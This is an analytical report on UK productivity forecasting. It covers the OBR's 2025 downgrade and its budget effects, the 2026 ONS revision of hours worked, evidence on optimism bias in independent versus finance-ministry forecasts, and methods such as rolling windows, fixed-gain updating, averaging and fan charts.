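In November 2025 the OBR lowered its forecast of medium-term productivity growth from 1.3 to 1.0 percent. The whole reduction came from TFP growth, which it cut from 1.1 to 0.8 percent, while it left the contribution of capital deepening at 0.2 percent. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025) says that the change did not reflect any particular government policy.

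The OBR's main argument was that the rebound it had been waiting for had not appeared. Earlier data had suggested that growth was returning to the OBR's assumed trend after the pandemic, but newer official figures showed output per hour falling by an average of 0.5 percent a year between mid-2023 and mid-2025. Even measures that corrected for the survey's problems put growth no higher than in the 2010s. The financial crisis was more than fifteen years in the past and the pandemic and energy shocks were receding, so the OBR found it harder to believe that temporary shocks were still holding productivity back.

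It then listed longer-lasting causes. Trade had grown quickly as a share of GDP from the early 1990s to the mid-2000s, which probably raised productivity. That share had stagnated since 2008, and the OBR expected it to fall because of Brexit and rising protectionism. Finance, manufacturing and information technology had contributed much less to growth since the mid-2000s, and the OBR saw no reason for them to recover soon. An ageing population would also move workers into health and social care, where measured productivity is relatively low.

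The new forecast still included a recovery. Moore reported in *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast* that trend growth would rise from 0.7 percent in 2026 to 0.8 percent in 2027 and 2028, 0.9 percent in 2029 and 1.0 percent in 2030. The OBR expected the effects of past shocks to fade and AI to contribute a little by the end of the period. The cut brought its forecast down to the top of the range of outside forecasts for Britain, which made it slightly optimistic by that standard rather than unusually so.

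### What the downgrade cost

Before the Budget, the IFS's rule of thumb was that each 0.1-point cut in annual productivity growth would add £7 billion to borrowing in 2029–30. Christensen and Thwaites estimated £14 billion for a 0.2-point cut, which is the same rate. IPPR's rule was £8.7 billion per 0.1 points, based on an OBR scenario in which growth was 0.7 points lower and the current budget £61 billion worse. On these estimates, a 0.3-point cut would cost £21 billion to £26 billion, at least twice Chancellor Rachel Reeves's £10 billion margin against her main target.

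The OBR estimated that the cut to its productivity forecast would, on its own, reduce revenue by about £16 billion. A simple calculation gives the same figure. Growth 0.3 points lower for four years makes the economy about 1.2 percent smaller. Taxes are about 38 percent of a GDP of roughly £3.5 trillion, or £1.3 trillion, and 1.2 percent of that is about £16 billion. The rules of thumb give larger numbers partly because they measure borrowing, which also includes interest on the extra debt.

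Yet the OBR raised its forecast of revenue in 2029–30 by £16 billion, before counting any new policy. Other changes to the forecast must therefore have added about £32 billion. The table shows how the margin changed between March and November, in billions of pounds for 2029–30.

| | £ billion |
|---|---|
| Margin in March 2025 | 10 |
| Lower productivity growth on its own | −16 |
| Other changes to revenue | +32 |
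| Higher forecast spending | −22 |
| Margin before Budget decisions | 4 |
| Budget decisions | +18 |
| Margin in November 2025 | 22 |

Two things offset the loss. The first was a shift in the composition of growth from company profits to pay. The OBR expected pay and prices to rise faster over the next two years than it had forecast in March. Over the whole forecast period, it raised its forecast of cumulative growth in labour income by 0.9 percentage points and cut its forecast for company profits by about 6 points. Britain taxes labour income at an effective rate of around 40 percent and profits at around 17 percent, so moving £10 billion from profits to pay raises about £2.3 billion. The government had also frozen income tax thresholds, so higher pay in cash terms pushed more people into higher bands.

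Revised data also affected the OBR's forecast. The ONS had raised its estimate of the size of the economy in 2024, and growth in early 2025 was faster than expected, so the OBR started from a GDP 1.1 percent higher than it had forecast in March. Because it also expected slower growth after that, its new forecast for GDP in 2029 was only 0.1 percent below the March one. The ONS also found that labour income was a smaller share of the economy than it had thought. The OBR therefore expected the share to fall less from then on, which raised its forecast of tax revenue.

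Only part of the £32 billion was a gain for the government. Higher inflation added £12 billion to spending by raising welfare payments and debt interest. Local authorities' spending added another £8 billion, which was unrelated to growth.

The underlying forecast changes therefore reduced the margin by £6 billion. Reeves raised taxes by £26 billion by 2029–30, enough to pay for £11 billion of extra spending and more than double the margin. The productivity downgrade received much of the attention before the Budget, but less than a quarter of the tax rise would have been enough to offset the forecast changes.

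This was partly luck, and the OBR warned that such offsetting changes might not recur. The £32 billion also depended on a pay forecast that could be as wrong as the old productivity forecast. The OBR calculated that productivity growth of only 0.5 percent a year would turn the £22 billion surplus into a £6 billion deficit. The median difference between its four-year borrowing forecasts and actual borrowing was £54 billion.

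### What drove the borrowing miss of 2024–25

The OBR's March 2023 and March 2024 forecasts of borrowing in 2024–25 were both about £65 billion too low, mainly for reasons other than productivity. The OBR forecast £85 billion in 2023 and £87 billion in 2024, but the government borrowed £152 billion.

The miss came from spending, which was £101 billion higher than the OBR had forecast in March 2023 and £64 billion higher than it had forecast in March 2024. Inflation lasted longer and interest rates stayed higher than expected after the energy shock of 2022, which raised welfare payments and debt interest. The new government's Autumn Budget of 2024 then increased departments' budgets substantially. The OBR could not have included that decision because it bases its forecasts on existing policy.

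Revenue was £35 billion higher than the OBR forecast in March 2023, even though the forecast had overestimated real growth. The OBR had underestimated inflation by more, and tax revenue depends on cash incomes. High inflation can therefore keep an overoptimistic productivity forecast from showing up in revenue, while the cost to the public finances comes through higher spending.

The effect was larger over five years. The OBR's July 2020 central scenario underestimated 2024–25 spending by £216 billion and revenue by £180 billion, so borrowing was only £36 billion higher than expected. The OBR had not foreseen the inflation that followed the pandemic. It thought higher energy prices might also have weakened productivity, but could not separate their effect from that of other events in those years.

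### The revised record

*Component approach to measuring labour productivity, UK*, published by the ONS in September 2026, gives a new estimate of hours worked. The ONS had previously relied on the average hours people reported in the Labour Force Survey, which for several years had implied that full-time employees took less holiday than the legal minimum. The new method uses more sources and assumes that workers take their full holiday entitlement, which lowers the estimate of hours worked and raises the estimate of output per hour. The ONS is still investigating the holiday assumption.

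Taylor (2026), in *Introducing our improved measure of productivity*, puts productivity growth at 1.3 percent a year between 2009 and 2019, up from the previous estimate of 0.7 percent. The Resolution Foundation's *Revision of labour* found that output per hour grew twice as fast between 2007 and 2019 as economists had thought. Forecasters had some warning, because the OECD reported in 2018 that countries relying on surveys to estimate average hours worked overestimated them and so underestimated productivity.

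The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October, compares the two methods for 2010 to 2024. Figures are in percent a year, and parts may not add up because of rounding.

| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Average hours per worker | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Output per worker | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Number of workers | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| GDP | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The revision makes the OBR's productivity forecasts look more accurate. An assumption of 2.2 percent annual growth was too high by 1.5 percentage points on the old figures for 2009 to 2019, and by 0.9 points on the new ones. The OBR concluded that its forecasts look less overoptimistic in some years, and that British productivity growth was closer to that of other large rich economies. Most of the forecasts would still lie above the actual path of productivity, but that path would no longer be nearly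 flat.

The revision hardly changes the budget record, because the tax base doesn't depend on how many hours it took to produce. GDP grew by almost the same amount under both methods, so any part of a GDP forecast error that productivity no longer explains must come from hours. The revision therefore supports IPPR only in part. IPPR was right that the data would change a great deal, but waiting for the new data would not have given the Treasury any more revenue.

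After the revision, the halfway rule that the OBR used until 2025 would give an assumption of 1.7 percent if the pre-crisis average is still about 2.1 percent. Using that figure without also lowering the forecast of average hours would overstate tax revenue. The OBR focuses on output per worker for this reason, and it planned to consider the new data in its next forecast. In October it kept its assumption for total factor productivity and expected output per hour to grow by 1.1 percent in 2031, only slightly faster than the new average for 2010 to 2024.

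Recent growth has been faster. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles (2026), in *Q3 2026*, report that output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.5 percent higher than a year earlier and 8.8 percent higher than in 2019, which is about 1.2 percent a year. Over the latest year, output rose 2.0 percent and hours fell 0.5 percent. The Productivity Institute's *The boom in the denominator*, written before the September revision, cautioned that productivity can rise because labour input has stopped growing, without any improvement in the economy's capabilities. Similarly, job cuts in the United States after 2001 helped raise productivity while tax receipts fell.

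## Whether independent forecasters did better than finance ministries

The OBR's productivity forecasts were too high for most of the fifteen years after 2010, although no minister controlled them. Britain had moved the official forecast out of the Treasury to prevent a different kind of error, political bias. The OBR's *Evaluating forecast accuracy* explains that the main reason was to reassure people that forecasts did not come from "politically motivated wishful thinking". A chancellor who forecasts fast growth can cut taxes and still appear to meet a deficit target, and may have left office by the time the revenue falls short.

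An independent forecaster doesn't have a finance ministry's political motive for optimism, but works with the same data and much the same economic models. Independent forecasts should be too high less often if political pressure causes much of the error, but independence should make little difference if the main difficulty is recognising a change in the productivity trend.

### Official forecasts in 33 countries

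The broadest evidence on official optimism comes from Jeffrey Frankel's *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011), which compares governments' forecasts of growth and the budget balance with outcomes in 33 countries. Twenty-six are European, because European Union rules led governments there to publish such forecasts. The other seven are the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Chile, Mexico and South Africa. The table gives the average bias, where positive numbers mean the forecasts were too optimistic.

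| | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, percentage points | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Budget balance, percent of GDP | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

Frankel thinks the bias grows with the forecast horizon because the distant future is more uncertain, which leaves more room for wishful thinking. In the United States and Britain, official budget forecasts three years ahead were too favourable by about 3 percent of GDP on average. That was roughly the size of their average deficit, so both governments kept forecasting that the deficit would disappear.

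Optimistic growth forecasts explain much of the optimism in budget forecasts. When growth fell one percentage point short of the forecast, the budget balance was worse than forecast by about half a percent of GDP. A growth bias of 1.8 points therefore accounts for about 0.9 of the 1.5 points of bias in budget forecasts three years ahead. The rest had other causes, such as spending more than planned.

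The three-year figures rely on only about six forecasts per country, and the sample includes the financial crisis. If a finance ministry forecast growth of 2 percent for 2009 and output fell by 4 percent, roughly what happened across the European Union, that 6-point error alone would add one point to the average error of six forecasts. The crisis also complicates Frankel's finding that official forecasts were most optimistic during booms, since governments made their forecasts for 2009 near the peak of a boom.

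But studies that ended before the crisis also found that official forecasts were too optimistic. Frankel cites Lars Jonung and Martin Larch's *Improving Fiscal Policy in the EU* (2006), which found that EU governments tended to overestimate growth when preparing their budgets. The bias was especially strong in Germany and in Italy, where it averaged about 0.6 percentage points a year. Britain was the exception. In Japan, Masahiro Ashiya found that official growth forecasts made 16 months ahead were too high by 0.7 percentage points and significantly less accurate than private ones.

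### The euro area's deficit limit

Fiscal rules can give governments another reason to make optimistic forecasts. The EU's Stability and Growth Pact limits budget deficits to 3 percent of GDP. A euro country that expects to exceed the limit can forecast faster growth to lower its projected deficit, and so avoid cutting spending or raising taxes for the time being.

Frankel found that, among the Western European countries in his sample, those bound by the pact overestimated growth two years ahead by almost a percentage point more than the others. Most of the difference came from booms. For every 1 percent that GDP was above its trend, the two-year budget forecasts of countries under the pact were too favourable by an extra 0.5 percent of GDP, compared with about 0.26 percent for all 33 countries together. This suggests that governments under the pact were more likely to treat a boom as permanent.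 But Frankel did not estimate a separate boom effect for countries outside the pact, so his results don't show how much of the difference the pact caused.

Evidence from the years before countries joined the euro supports the idea that incentives matter. To join, a government had to show that its actual deficit was low enough, so an optimistic forecast did little to help. Frankel found that future members' budget forecasts were not optimistic in the five years before they joined, although their growth forecasts were too high.

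Frankel and Schreger (2013) studied the question further in *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone*. According to *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, every year until the crisis of 2010, most euro countries with deficits above 3 percent of GDP forecast that their deficits would fall below that limit. If the errors had been random, some of those forecasts would have been above the limit.

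### Chile's expert panels

Frankel's main example of a country that avoided the problem is Chile, whose public finances depend heavily on the price of copper. In 2000 the government adopted a rule for the structural balance, which is the balance the budget would have if the economy and the copper price were at their long-run levels. The rule became law in 2006. In the middle of each year, one panel of outside experts estimates how far output is from its trend, and another estimates the medium-term price of copper.

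In an invented example, copper sells for $3 a pound and brings the government $9 billion a year. The panel decides that the long-run price is $2, which would bring in $5 billion. The government can plan to spend only that $5 billion and must save the rest. If the price later falls to $1.50, the government can run a larger deficit because the panel's price is above the market price. The finance minister still decides what to spend the money on, but not how much of a boom to treat as permanent.

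Chile saved most of the extra revenue when copper prices rose between 2003 and 2008, despite strong political pressure to spend it. In the 2009 recession, it increased spending without damaging its credit. Its official forecasts also tended to be too pessimistic. One year ahead, they underestimated growth by 0.8 percentage points and the budget balance by 1.4 percent of GDP on average.

These averages are weaker evidence for the panels than they appear, because they cover 1977 to 2009 and the rule began only in 2000. Copper also became much more expensive in the later years, which made any cautious forecast look too low. Official budget forecasts in Canada, New Zealand and South Africa, which also export commodities but did not have Chile's panels, were also too pessimistic on average. Canada may have been deliberately cautious to avoid missing its balanced-budget target. Finance ministries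 can therefore avoid optimism when missing a target would embarrass them more than a pessimistic forecast would.

### CBO and the White House

The United States offers a better test, because an independent office, CBO, and the administration have forecast the same economy at about the same time of year for decades. In 2023, CBO compared its forecasts with the administration's and with the Blue Chip average of private forecasters. The table shows the results in percentage points a year for two-year forecasts made from 1980 to 2021 and five-year forecasts made from 1979 to 2018.

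| | CBO | Administration | Blue Chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP growth, two years: bias | 0.0 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Real GDP growth, two years: mean absolute error | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Real GDP growth, five years: bias | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Real GDP growth, five years: mean absolute error | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| GDP growth in current dollars, five years: bias | +0.7 | +0.8 | +0.8 |

The administration's forecasts of real growth were more optimistic than CBO's by 0.3 percentage points a year at both horizons. Over five years that adds up to about 1.5 percent of GDP, or about a quarter of a percent of GDP in federal revenue. CBO and the private forecasters had almost the same record, so a public body can apparently forecast as well as private firms without having their incentives. The forecasters differed much less in the typical size of their errors than in their bias, because recessions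 and recoveries surprised all of them.

Growth in current dollars, shown in the last row of the table, matters more for tax revenue, and all three forecasters overestimated it by about the same amount. CBO was less optimistic than the administration about real growth but overestimated inflation in the price of output by more, about 0.5 points a year against 0.3. CBO also did worse on interest rates. Its five-year forecasts for three-month Treasury bills were too high by 1.2 points on average, compared with 0.8 for the administration, whose large errors in both directions partly cancelled out.

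Part of the gap in real growth may come from different policy assumptions rather than bias. The administration assumes that Congress will pass the president's budget, and most presidents believe that their policies will raise growth, while CBO assumes that current law will stay in place. Laws passed later can therefore make CBO look too pessimistic. In January 2017, CBO forecast average growth of 2.2 percent for 2017 and 2018, but growth averaged 2.6 percent, helped by a tax cut that Congress passed that December.

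The differences in accuracy are also rarely statistically significant. CBO compared its forecasts with the administration's for 20 combinations of variable and horizon, using a measure that penalises large errors more heavily. CBO's were significantly more accurate in four and the administration's in none. In 16 tests between CBO and Blue Chip, each was significantly more accurate once.

The historical gap is small compared with some recent ones. In 2025 the White House expected growth of about 3 percent a year over the next few years, while CBO expected about 1.8 percent from 2027, according to CRFB's *CBO Releases Economic Projections From 2025 to 2028*.

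### The Treasury's cautious assumption, 1997 to 2010

Before it created the OBR, Britain tried to remove optimism while leaving the forecast in the Treasury. Gordon Brown, chancellor from 1997 to 2007, based the public finance projections on a trend growth rate a quarter of a percentage point below the Treasury's central estimate. In 2002, for example, the projections used 2.5 percent instead of 2.75 percent. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, checked whether this assumption and several others were reasonable and cautious.

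Britain's growth forecasts were fairly accurate for a while, which fits Jonung and Larch's finding that Britain was the exception in Europe. Its borrowing forecasts were inaccurate. Conway recalled in *OBR* that Brown had repeatedly borrowed more than he promised, and Frankel estimated the bias in British budget forecasts three years ahead at about 3 percent of GDP.

The safety margin was too small to prevent this. Lowering forecast growth by a quarter of a point a year for three years makes forecast GDP about 0.75 percent smaller. Taxes are a little over a third of GDP, so forecast revenue falls by less than 0.3 percent of GDP, or about a tenth of the average error.

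The Treasury was also cautious about only some of the assumptions that determined borrowing. After the stock market fell between 2000 and 2003, it expected tax receipts to recover as a share of GDP, and they recovered more slowly than it forecast. It also increased its spending plans. The auditors checked individual assumptions and made no forecast of their own, so they could approve every assumption on their list even when the borrowing forecast was too low. The financial crisis then reduced output and receipts from banks and property by far more than a margin of a quarter of a point a year could offset.

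### Comparing the OBR with the Treasury

An early comparison by Conway favoured the Treasury. The OBR's first year-ahead growth forecast, made in June 2010, missed by 1.4 percentage points, while the Treasury's average error since 1990 was 1.3. Conway called the OBR's record considerably worse, but the difference was 0.1 points and the OBR's figure came from a single forecast.

In 2023, *The OBR's forecast performance* gave a fuller comparison. It evaluated the OBR's 27 forecasts since 2010 and set its record against the Treasury's over the previous 20 years. The OBR had tended to overestimate real growth and underestimate borrowing. According to the government's summary in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the HM Treasury*, the OBR was about as accurate as outside forecasters, and its GDP and borrowing forecasts had typically been more accurate than the Treasury's.

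One objection is that the two institutions faced different shocks. The Treasury's 20 years ended with the financial crisis, while the OBR's record includes the pandemic and the 2022 energy price shock. Nobody knows what the Treasury would have forecast for 2020, or the OBR for 2008.

Because of the pandemic, the OBR's score also depends on which forecast an evaluator chooses. In March 2020, before the first lockdown, the OBR forecast a deficit of £58 billion for 2024–25, according to *OBR forecast evaluation*, published by ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales. That was roughly £95 billion too low, more than twice the error in the July 2020 scenario. The OBR evaluated the July scenario because it made the March forecast before it understood the pandemic. That is a reasonable way to learn about its methods, but it leaves out a shock that a finance minister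 relying on the March forecast had to deal with.

Policy changes also distort the score. Borrowing in 2022–23 was only £21.5 billion higher than the OBR forecast in March 2021, but new policies, mainly help with energy bills, added £79 billion, and other differences, such as unexpectedly high corporation tax, took off £57 billion. If the government had offered less help, the OBR's error would have been smaller, or borrowing would even have fallen below the forecast, although the OBR's forecasting skill would have been the same.

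Comparing forecasts made at the same time avoids most of this problem. In its July 2025 evaluation, quoted by MNI, a financial news service, the OBR reported that it had underestimated growth one year ahead by 0.4 percentage points on average and overestimated it at longer horizons. Outside forecasters in Britain showed the same pattern, which suggests that the OBR's medium-term optimism came mainly from beliefs most forecasters shared. The American comparison also avoids the problem, since CBO and the White House faced the same recessions and productivity slowdown.

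The objection is stronger against comparisons between countries. Canada, New Zealand, South Africa and Chile export commodities, and commodity prices rose strongly during much of the 2000s, so their cautious records may be partly due to good luck. Frankel also warns that the commodity exporters in his sample are unusual, because only fairly transparent governments publish their budget forecasts.

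### Errors that independence doesn't prevent

An independent office still depends on information from the government. ICAEW reports that the Treasury knew about £10 billion of spending pressures before the OBR's March 2024 forecast but did not tell the OBR. Governments also publish tight long-term spending plans and later replace them with more generous ones. The OBR found that this has often caused errors in its spending forecasts, and the October 2021 Spending Review alone added £39.5 billion to departmental budgets. Frankel points out that US politicians have passed tax cuts with expiry dates they did not intend to keep, so that CBO's baseline shows a smaller loss of revenue.

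Independent forecasts can be of little help when they share the government's mistake. Frankel's leading example of official optimism is the White House forecast of 2001, which projected surpluses of nearly $5 trillion over ten years. Frankel thinks this helped persuade Congress to cut taxes. But CBO projected $5.6 trillion that January, and its estimate of revenue for fiscal 2002 was $15 billion higher than the administration's. Congress would have seen a large surplus with either forecast.

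CBO's review lists the developments that forecasters collectively missed: recessions and the slow recoveries after them, changes in productivity trends, swings in oil prices, the long fall in interest rates, the fall in workers' share of income, revisions to data, and the pandemic. Both CBO and the Federal Reserve, which is also independent, tended to underestimate growth in the 1980s and 1990s and to overestimate it after 2000.

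Other forecasters also made the productivity errors that followed the three changes in trend since 1973. CBO explains that average productivity growth is usually stable for long periods, which makes it a useful guide until it changes. The causes of a change, such as new technology and shifts in investment or education, become clear only several years later.

Changes in productivity growth can cause larger forecast errors than political optimism does. The administration's five-year growth forecasts were on average 0.3 percentage points a year more optimistic than CBO's, while CBO's January 1997 projection underestimated productivity growth by about 1.7 points a year. The Clinton administration and the Blue Chip forecasters also missed most of that acceleration in productivity.

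## Which forecasting methods reduced error and bias

Independent offices and finance ministries missed the same changes in productivity growth, so moving the forecast to a different institution does little to reduce that kind of error. Some forecasting methods help forecasters recognise a new trend sooner, and others protect the budget when forecasters recognise it late.

### How many years to average

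Most official forecasters start from an average of past productivity growth and must decide how many years to include. A long window smooths out recessions and rebounds, but if the trend has changed, it also includes years from before the change. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) illustrates this with a series of 500 observations whose mean changes after the 250th. An average of the last 250 is close to the new mean, while an average of all 500 falls halfway between the old mean and the new one.

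A rough calculation gives the size of the trade-off for productivity. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, found that annual US productivity growth varies by roughly 1.5 percentage points, about as much as the trend shifted in the 1970s and 1990s. The random error in an average of n years is then about 1.5 ÷ √n. If the trend also changed by 1.5 points five years ago, a ten-year average gives half its weight to the old trend, which adds an error of 0.75 points. The table combines the two errors, in percentage points a year.

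| Window | Typical error if the trend is unchanged | Typical error if the trend changed five years ago |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 10 years | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 25 years | 0.3 | 1.2 |

The best window therefore depends on whether the trend has changed recently, which the forecaster doesn't know. CBO compromises by using a 25-year average of TFP growth that gives recent years twice the weight of the earliest ones (Edelberg and Werling 2019, *How CBO Develops the Economic Projections Underlying Its Long-Term Budget Projections*). The weighting makes the average respond only slightly faster to a change in trend. If the weights fall in a straight line, the last five years count for 26 percent of the average, compared with 20 percent under equal weights. The choice of window mattered in 2019. TFP growth had averaged 1.5 percent a year since 1950 and a little over 1.2 percent since 1990,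 while the weighted 25-year average, which CBO used, was 1.1 percent.

The table is a small test of two forecasting methods on Australian data. It uses average growth in output per hour by decade from the Australian Treasury's *Treasury Submission to the Select Committee on Productivity in Australia* (2026), with 1.1 percent for the 2010s. One method forecasts each decade by repeating the previous decade's growth, and the other by averaging every decade since 1960. Figures are in percent a year, and errors are forecast minus actual growth.

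| Decade | Outturn | Previous decade | Error | All decades since 1960 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 1.2 | 2.4 | +1.2 | 2.4 | +1.2 |
| 1990s | 2.3 | 1.2 | −1.1 | 2.0 | −0.3 |
| 2000s | 1.4 | 2.3 | +0.9 | 2.1 | +0.7 |
| 2010s | 1.1 | 1.4 | +0.3 | 1.9 | +0.8 |
| Bias | | | +0.3 | | +0.6 |
| Mean absolute error | | | 0.9 | | 0.8 |

The short window halved the bias because growth was mostly falling and the window dropped the fast years sooner. Its average error was slightly larger because it projected the slow growth of the 1980s into the fast 1990s. Four decades are too few to establish which window is better, but they show that a method can reduce bias without reducing error.

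In a briefing for ministers, the Australian Treasury (2022) estimated that its change from a 30-year average to a 20-year one would lower forecast GDP by around 3.1 percent by 2032–33. Some economists wanted an even shorter window. MacroBusiness' *Productivity collapse blows deep hole in federal budget* (2025) quotes Paul Bloxham, HSBC's chief economist for Australia, as calling the new assumption "unrealistically high" and noting that productivity growth had averaged about 0.1 percent over the past decade. But the pandemic had distorted the later part of that decade, and output per hour grew by 1.0 percent in the year to December 2025. Bloxham expected long-run growth of about 0.4 percent, so he didn't rely on the ten-year average alone.

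Statisticians have tried using the data to choose the window, the span of past data used to make a forecast. In the simulations in *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026), this lost almost no accuracy when the relationships were stable and cut forecast errors by more than a quarter when they changed. *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity* (2019) found that windows of 10 to 20 years worked best for monthly US inflation. Productivity forecasters have much less data, since the annual US series has fewer than 80 observations and about three changes in trend. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) concludes that no fully satisfactory way of choosing a window seems to exist.

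### Updating by a fixed fraction

A forecaster can avoid choosing a window by adjusting the estimate a little every year. The standard tool is the Kalman filter, a method for tracking something that moves slowly when each measurement of it is noisy. In the version that Edge and her colleagues used, it reduces to one line:

new estimate = old estimate + λ × (latest growth − old estimate)

The fraction λ, called the gain, depends on how much the trend moves compared with the noise. The gain used for annual data was 0.115, which is right if the trend typically moves about an eighth as much in a year as the noise does. The formula gives more weight to recent years, and on average its data are about as old as those in a simple 16-year average.

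Suppose a forecaster believes that trend growth is 1.5 percent and then sees growth of 2.5 percent year after year. The gap is one point, so the estimate rises by 0.115 points after the first year, to about 1.62 percent. After the second year it rises by 0.115 of the remaining 0.885-point gap, to about 1.72 percent. The table continues the example and adds the lower and higher gains that the three economists also tried.

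| Years at 2.5 percent | Gain of 0.08 | Gain of 0.115 | Gain of 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 1.62 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 1.72 | 1.81 | 2.02 |
| 5 | 1.83 | 1.96 | 2.21 |
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.21 | 2.42 |

With the middle gain, the forecaster needs almost six years to close half the gap. A ten-year forecast made after three years would still put output per hour about 6.5 percent too low. A higher gain shortens the delay but makes the forecaster react more to a single good year that turns out to be noise. Nobody knows the correct gain with any precision. One estimate that Edge and her colleagues cite has a 90 percent confidence interval that includes zero, and a gain of zero would mean never changing the forecast.

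#### How the formula compared with real forecasts

Edge and her colleagues applied the formula to the figures available each January and compared the results with published forecasts. The table shows some of these forecasts, in percent a year. The Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) advises the US president, and the Survey of Professional Forecasters covers mainly private economists.

| Estimate made early in | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2004 |
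|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| CEA | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Formula, with data available at the time | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Formula, with data as revised by 2004 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The formula's estimates rose and fell with those of the professional forecasters, even though it used only past productivity growth. The same was largely true in the 1970s, when the CEA lowered its estimate of trend growth from 2.8 percent in 1970 to 2.4 in 1974, 2.1 in 1977 and 1.5 in 1979, while the formula's estimate fell from 2.6 percent in 1970 to 1.4 in 1980.

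This makes the formula a good description of how forecasters learn, but it is weak evidence that the formula would have improved their forecasts. In 1997 and 1999 its forecasts were further than CBO's from the 2.9 percent growth that followed the mid-1990s. Better data would have helped early on, since the official figure for 1996 growth was 0.7 percent in January 1997 and 2.7 percent three years later. But even with the revised figures, the formula would have given only 1.8 percent in 1999, so slow learning accounts for more of that year's error than bad data does.

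The formula would have been more useful in Britain. A forecaster who started at 2.2 percent in 2010 and saw growth of 0.6 percent a year would have lowered the estimate to about 1.5 percent by 2015 and 1.3 percent by 2017, close to the 1.2 percent that the OBR adopted in a single step that November. The formula would have made smaller errors before then than the OBR did. Its estimate would also have kept falling over the next eight years, when the OBR made no large change, to about 0.9 percent by 2025, slightly below the 1.0 percent that the ONS now reports for 2010 to 2024.

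#### Relying on the last two years

In *Improving Forecasting Accuracy at the OBR*, Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2026) proposed a method that adapts much faster to the UK parliament's Treasury Committee. Their smooth random walk forecasts average growth from the previous two years, so it doesn't keep predicting a return to an older average. Before the pandemic, it was substantially more accurate than the OBR at horizons beyond about five quarters. With data up to 2025, the two performed similarly for about ten quarters, after which the OBR's errors were increasingly larger. The OBR could use the method as a check without rebuilding its model.

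The test favours the method for two reasons. British productivity growth fell and stayed low, which suits any forecast that extends recent weakness. The comparison also predates the September 2026 revision, which raised measured growth for the 2010s and so removed some of the OBR's apparent overestimate.

A two-year average of productivity growth would have done badly as a forecast in the United States. With the data available in January 1997, it would have given about 0.5 percent, less than half of CBO's projection, just as growth was speeding up. In January 2001 it would have given about 3.7 percent, a full point above CBO's assumption, which would have made the projected surpluses larger still. Using about 150 years of data from 18 countries, Lunsford and West (2024) found in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* that a year with productivity growth one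 point above average was typically followed by a year only 0.1 points above average. Two years of growth are therefore of little use for predicting the next ten unless the trend has changed.

Other indicators may help forecasters detect a shift in long-run growth. In *Following the Trend*, Antolin-Diaz, Drechsel and Petrella used a model that extracts the common movement from many economic series and allows long-run growth to drift. They report that it detects shifts promptly with real-time data and dates the American slowdown to before the Great Recession. This is promising for detecting a shift, but a forecaster must still guess how long it will last.

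### Averaging several forecasters

Averaging forecasts reduces error when some are too high and others too low. If one forecaster expects growth of 1.0 percent, another expects 2.0 percent, and actual growth is 1.2 percent, their errors average 0.5 points, but their combined forecast of 1.5 percent is off by 0.3. If they instead expect 2.0 and 2.4 percent, both are too high and averaging doesn't help, because the combined forecast is off by 1.0 point, the same as their average error.

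Forecasts of trend productivity tend to miss in the same direction, so averaging them usually helps little. The three published American estimates of early 1997 average 1.3 percent, and all three were at least 1.5 points too low. The Blue Chip average of private forecasters has been about as accurate as CBO's forecasts over the decades. In Britain, NIESR found that most other forecasters had shared the OBR's optimism about productivity since 2010. Averaging the two Australian forecasts above wouldn't have helped either, because they missed in the same direction in every decade.

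Averaging across methods is still an easy precaution. *High-dimensional forecasting* suggests combining forecasts that discount the past at different speeds, so that the result doesn't depend on one guess about the right speed. Averaging can't correct a mistaken belief that every forecaster holds, however. A budget office also needs forecasts of wages, profits and prices that are consistent with each other, and averaging separate forecasts may not produce them.

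### Publishing a range

Unlike a single number, a fan chart shows how wrong a forecast might be. It surrounds the central forecast with bands that widen over time. To draw one, the forecaster measures the spread of past errors at each horizon and applies it to the new forecast. CBO's five-year forecasts of real growth, for instance, have missed by an average of 0.8 percentage points a year. If the errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of outcomes should fall within 1.0 point of the forecast. A forecast of 1.8 percent then has a likely range of 0.8 to 2.8 percent, and after five years GDP would be about 10 percent higher at the top of that range than at the bottom.

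Fan charts rely on future errors resembling past ones. Before the financial crisis, many analysts estimated risk from a short, calm period, so their ranges were too narrow. Fan charts are also unreliable when the central forecast is biased. If it is regularly too high, as the OBR's productivity forecasts were, most outcomes fall in the lower half of the chart.

Forecasters can also publish scenarios, which rely on imagination rather than past errors. In its October 2024 evaluation, the OBR found that interest rates had turned out close to its high scenario. Inflation had often exceeded its high-inflation scenarios, and the OBR concluded that it could have used more extreme assumptions.

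#### Ranges for ten years and longer

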